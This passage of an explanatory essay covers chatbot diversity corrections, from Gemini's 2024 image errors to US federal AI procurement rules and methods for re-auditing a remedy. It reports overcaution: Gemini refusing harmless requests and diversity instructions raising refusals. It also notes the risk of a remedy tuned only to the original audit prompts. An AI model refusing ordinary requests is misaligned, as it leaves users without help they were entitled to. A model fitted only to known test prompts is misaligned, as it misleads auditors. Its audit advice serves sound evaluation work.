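In the best-known overcorrection, users of Google's Gemini found in February 2024 that its image feature drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people and changed the race of America's founders. Google stopped the feature from producing images of people. It said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It also said the model had become overcautious and refused some harmless requests.

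The episode is old and the feature has since changed, but nearly two years later Espín-Noboa and Méndez found milder versions of both problems in text. Instructions about diversity lowered accuracy and increased refusals.

The Google images of the founders of the United States were false because they changed the race of particular people. But "Name 10 philosophers" has thousands of correct answers, so replacing Hobbes with Amo doesn't make the list false. It would be false to put Amo among the ancient Greeks, to credit him with a book he didn't write, or to invent an African philosopher. A correction can therefore change which answer the user gets, but only when a question has more than one true answer.

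Google's users also couldn't see the rule that was changing their pictures. If Google had told them that its chatbot varied people's appearance by default and let them turn this off, the results would still have been silly, but users could have understood and avoided them.

### American limits on ideological adjustments

The Gemini pictures helped to shape American policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In its opening section, he criticized a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order covers language models that federal agencies buy. It doesn't directly regulate the chatbots students use, but it could still affect them, because a developer may not want to maintain a separate version for the government.

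Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order requires models to be truthful and neutral, and forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

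The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out presidential orders, issued its instructions that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality rule without the words "such as DEI". OMB told agencies to update their buying procedures by 11 March 2026. Sellers must provide at least a use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for a model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests. OMB's instructions expire in December 2027 unless it extends them.

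The order was still in force in the autumn of 2026, but agencies were applying it in different ways. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them standard contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had softened its contract wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the GSA's new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers. The government may still test models for bias, ideological content nobody asked for and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time.

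The executive order (govinfo, 2025) makes a seller pay the cost of removing a model if an agency ends the contract because the seller broke the rules and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time. The GSA clause caps the seller's liability for this cost at 25% of the value of the affected order.

The case for such limits is strongest when a developer changes answers secretly, because users can't object to a rule they don't know about. Someone who asks a government chatbot a historical question should get an accurate answer. In the physics audit, the instructions that made lists more diverse also made them less accurate, which is a practical reason for caution. A company's staff also have no special authority to decide which imbalances in the historical record the public needs corrected.

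The case against the order is that "ideological" has no agreed meaning here. The order targets only intentional judgments, so a developer could be penalized for adding Amo but not for a model that leaves him out by default. Government officials decide what counts as bias, so the standard could change with each administration, and a cautious company might stop testing for racial gaps altogether.

Companies also objected, though they had their own interests. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of GSA's June draft, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among their complaints. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, had raised the principles and the government's planned tests in its comments on an earlier draft. Some critics welcomed the final clause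 but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

On my reading, the order's wording allows most of the remedies above. A user may ask for Black philosophers. A chatbot may say that its list includes several traditions, because the user can then see that choice. Filling a factual gap about Amo fits the order's requirement for historical accuracy. A hidden instruction to add Black names to every list would be the riskiest remedy and the most likely to repeat Google's mistake. But nobody can be sure how an agency would apply the rule to a list of philosophers.

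### Testing again

After a change, the auditor should repeat the original audit with the same prompts, settings and rules for deciding who is Black. Chatbots also change for unrelated reasons, so the old and new versions are best run in the same week. With Wikipedia edits there is no old version to run, but an auditor can save the chatbot's answers before the editing starts and compare the philosophers whose articles changed with similar philosophers whose articles didn't.

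Someone who didn't work on the remedy should write new prompts for the test, because the developer may have improved only the answers to the original ones. In an invented example, an auditor sends 40 new prompts to both versions, twenty times each. Four of the prompts lead the old version to name at least one Black philosopher, compared with 14 for the new version. Eleven prompts gained a Black philosopher and one lost the only one it had. If the remedy had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as eleven to one would happen only about 0.6% of the time.

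The new prompts should include some that the remedy should not affect, such as "Who taught Aristotle?" or "Name five ancient Greek philosophers", to check that the answers stay the same. Asking for Black philosophers directly is also useful, because the new version may refuse more often.

The auditor should repeat the earlier checks on names and works for every answer, and also count refusals and unusable answers. If a new version refuses 40 of 100 requests and gives excellent lists for the other 60, an average over the 60 won't reflect the 40 refusals. Espín-Noboa and Méndez calculated diversity and parity only from usable answers and names they could match, so readers need to consider those scores alongside their figures for refusals and accuracy.

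The auditor should also check whether any group now appears less often, because each person the remedy adds to a list of ten takes someone else's place. Here is an invented result from 100 lists of ten names.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black philosophers | 10 | 60 |
| Asian and Middle Eastern philosophers | 80 | 40 |
| Latin American philosophers | 10 | 5 |
| White philosophers | 900 | 895 |
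| Names with a false description | 5 | 20 |

Black philosophers gained 50 places, but 45 of those places came from the other two under-represented groups. The model might have learned to include one or two people from outside the usual European canon and then changed only which ones it included. An audit that counted only Black philosophers would show a sixfold improvement but miss both the other groups' losses and the 15 extra false descriptions.

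Some people within the group can lose out too. If 45 of the 60 names are W. E. B. Du Bois, or all 60 are American men, the remedy has done little for African philosophers or Black women. The auditor can check this by counting how many different people appear and repeating the comparison by gender and region. These checks involve small numbers, so a surprising loss is a reason to collect more answers before attributing it to the remedy.
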